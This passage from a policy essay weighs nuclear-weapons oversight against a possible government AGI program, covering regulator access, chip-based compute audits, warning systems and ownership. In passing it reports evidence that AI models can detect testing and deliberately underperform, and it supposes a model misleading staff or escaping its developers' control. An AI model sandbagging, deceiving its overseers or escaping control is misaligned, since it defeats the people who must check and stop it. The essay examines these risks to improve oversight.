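The most serious mismatch with an AGI program concerns weapon design, which neither the Board nor Britain's regulator oversees. Both can still do most of their job, because an inspector can judge a sprinkler or a crane without knowing how a warhead works. In an AGI program, however, the model would be both the hazard and the product. If Congress copied the weapons exclusion by barring overseers from reviewing the model's design, the overseers would have little to inspect except the building.

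Plutonium also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may deliberately perform badly. The paper recommends giving the board the same access as on-site contractors. That would solve the problem the Board had in 2026, when the Department withheld information, but it would not be enough if the model had misled the project's own staff. An AI board would probably need its own testers, with enough computing power to run their own experiments.

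The Board's ordinary procedure is also a problem because it is slow: it can take 530 days even when the Secretary agrees. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield wrote that the few companies able to train frontier models did so only once or twice a year. Even at that pace, a developer could train up to three frontier models in 530 days.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the President. In its first year, that system cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Because a fast warning only helps if the recipient is ready to act on it, Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes letting the President order an immediate halt.

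Some checks might be easier for AI than for nuclear work. Frontier training needs a huge number of advanced chips, and Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 could use five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. A site like that is hard to hide. Belfield also describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run.

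The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing, which could suit a classified program. An auditor could detect an unapproved training run this way but couldn't tell whether an approved one was safe.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In 1974 the weapons plants stayed outside a licensing system that had taken twenty years to build. AI has no comparable system yet. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, has relied on voluntary cooperation, and a June 2026 draft bill would have written the office into law to develop standards and voluntary guidance, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Congress could still write one set of rules for both companies and government.

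But the lack of a regulator is also a danger. The NRC had decades of experience in 1987 and still told Congress that it wasn't equipped to regulate the weapons plants. A new AI regulator would have much less experience, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If a crash program began before then, its managers would write the safety rules because nobody else had any, which would be more like the Manhattan Project in 1942 than the breakup of the AEC in 1974.

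The government might also let private companies build AGI and then buy it from them. The NRC licenses the private factories that make the Navy's reactor fuel, which is a good precedent for keeping an AI company with defense contracts under a civilian regulator. But the NRC does not regulate the plutonium work at Los Alamos, even though a company runs the lab, because the government owns the plant.

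So ownership could matter a great deal, and it may be hard to determine. A company might train a model in its own data center, give the Pentagon a modified copy and keep selling the original. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the President might be able to use the Defense Production Act to take control of AI development without formally nationalizing it. The act lets the government require companies to accept defense contracts, though lawyers dispute how far the law goes.

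*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related worry, that legal protections written for makers of weapons and military equipment could shield AI companies when their models fail. The framework would sort models into hazard levels, as the Department does with nuclear facilities, and station independent examiners inside companies. It cites the Pentagon's practice of keeping staff in its contractors' factories as an example of good oversight. But those staff work for the customer, and the weapons plants show that oversight by the customer can fail when the customer is in a hurry.

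A government project could be safer than private development for reasons unrelated to regulation. Companies race each other, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was getting ahead. A single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying about domestic rivals. It could also have better security. The paper cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights.

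These are real advantages, but a national project would still be racing other countries. Belfield favors a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, and expects it to be safer, less adversarial and more legitimate than either a corporate or a purely national project. A program run by US defense agencies alone would be one of the alternatives Belfield wants to avoid.

AI hazards are also less local than nuclear ones. New Mexico can threaten the Department's waste permit because the waste is in New Mexico, and people near a plant have an obvious reason to complain. A model could do harm anywhere, so no single state would have the same stake or the same legal grounds to intervene. A state might dispute the air-pollution permit for a data center's gas turbines, but that wouldn't address the dangers of the model. The wider danger could create more pressure in Congress, since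 every member's voters would be at risk, but only if they knew about it.

AGI could cause fast or irreversible harm, which makes the nuclear record more worrying. Safety at the weapons plants improved mostly after things had gone wrong, and Congress created the Board more than forty years after the first plants opened. When the Department restricted the Board's access in 2018, Congress took 19 months to respond. If a model could escape its developers' control in days, a correction that slow would come too late. Experts disagree about how likely such an escape is, but even someone who thinks the danger is small has a reason to settle who can stop the program before the program starts.

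Secrecy is probably the weakest reason for an exemption. Britain's nuclear regulator and the NRC both employ people with clearances who inspect classified work, and an AI regulator could do the same. But it would need access to more of the classified information than they do. British inspectors can assess a building without seeing the Ministry of Defence's reasoning about the warhead inside. An AI regulator that couldn't see the program's reasoning about its model would have to rely on the program's own judgment of whether the model was safe.
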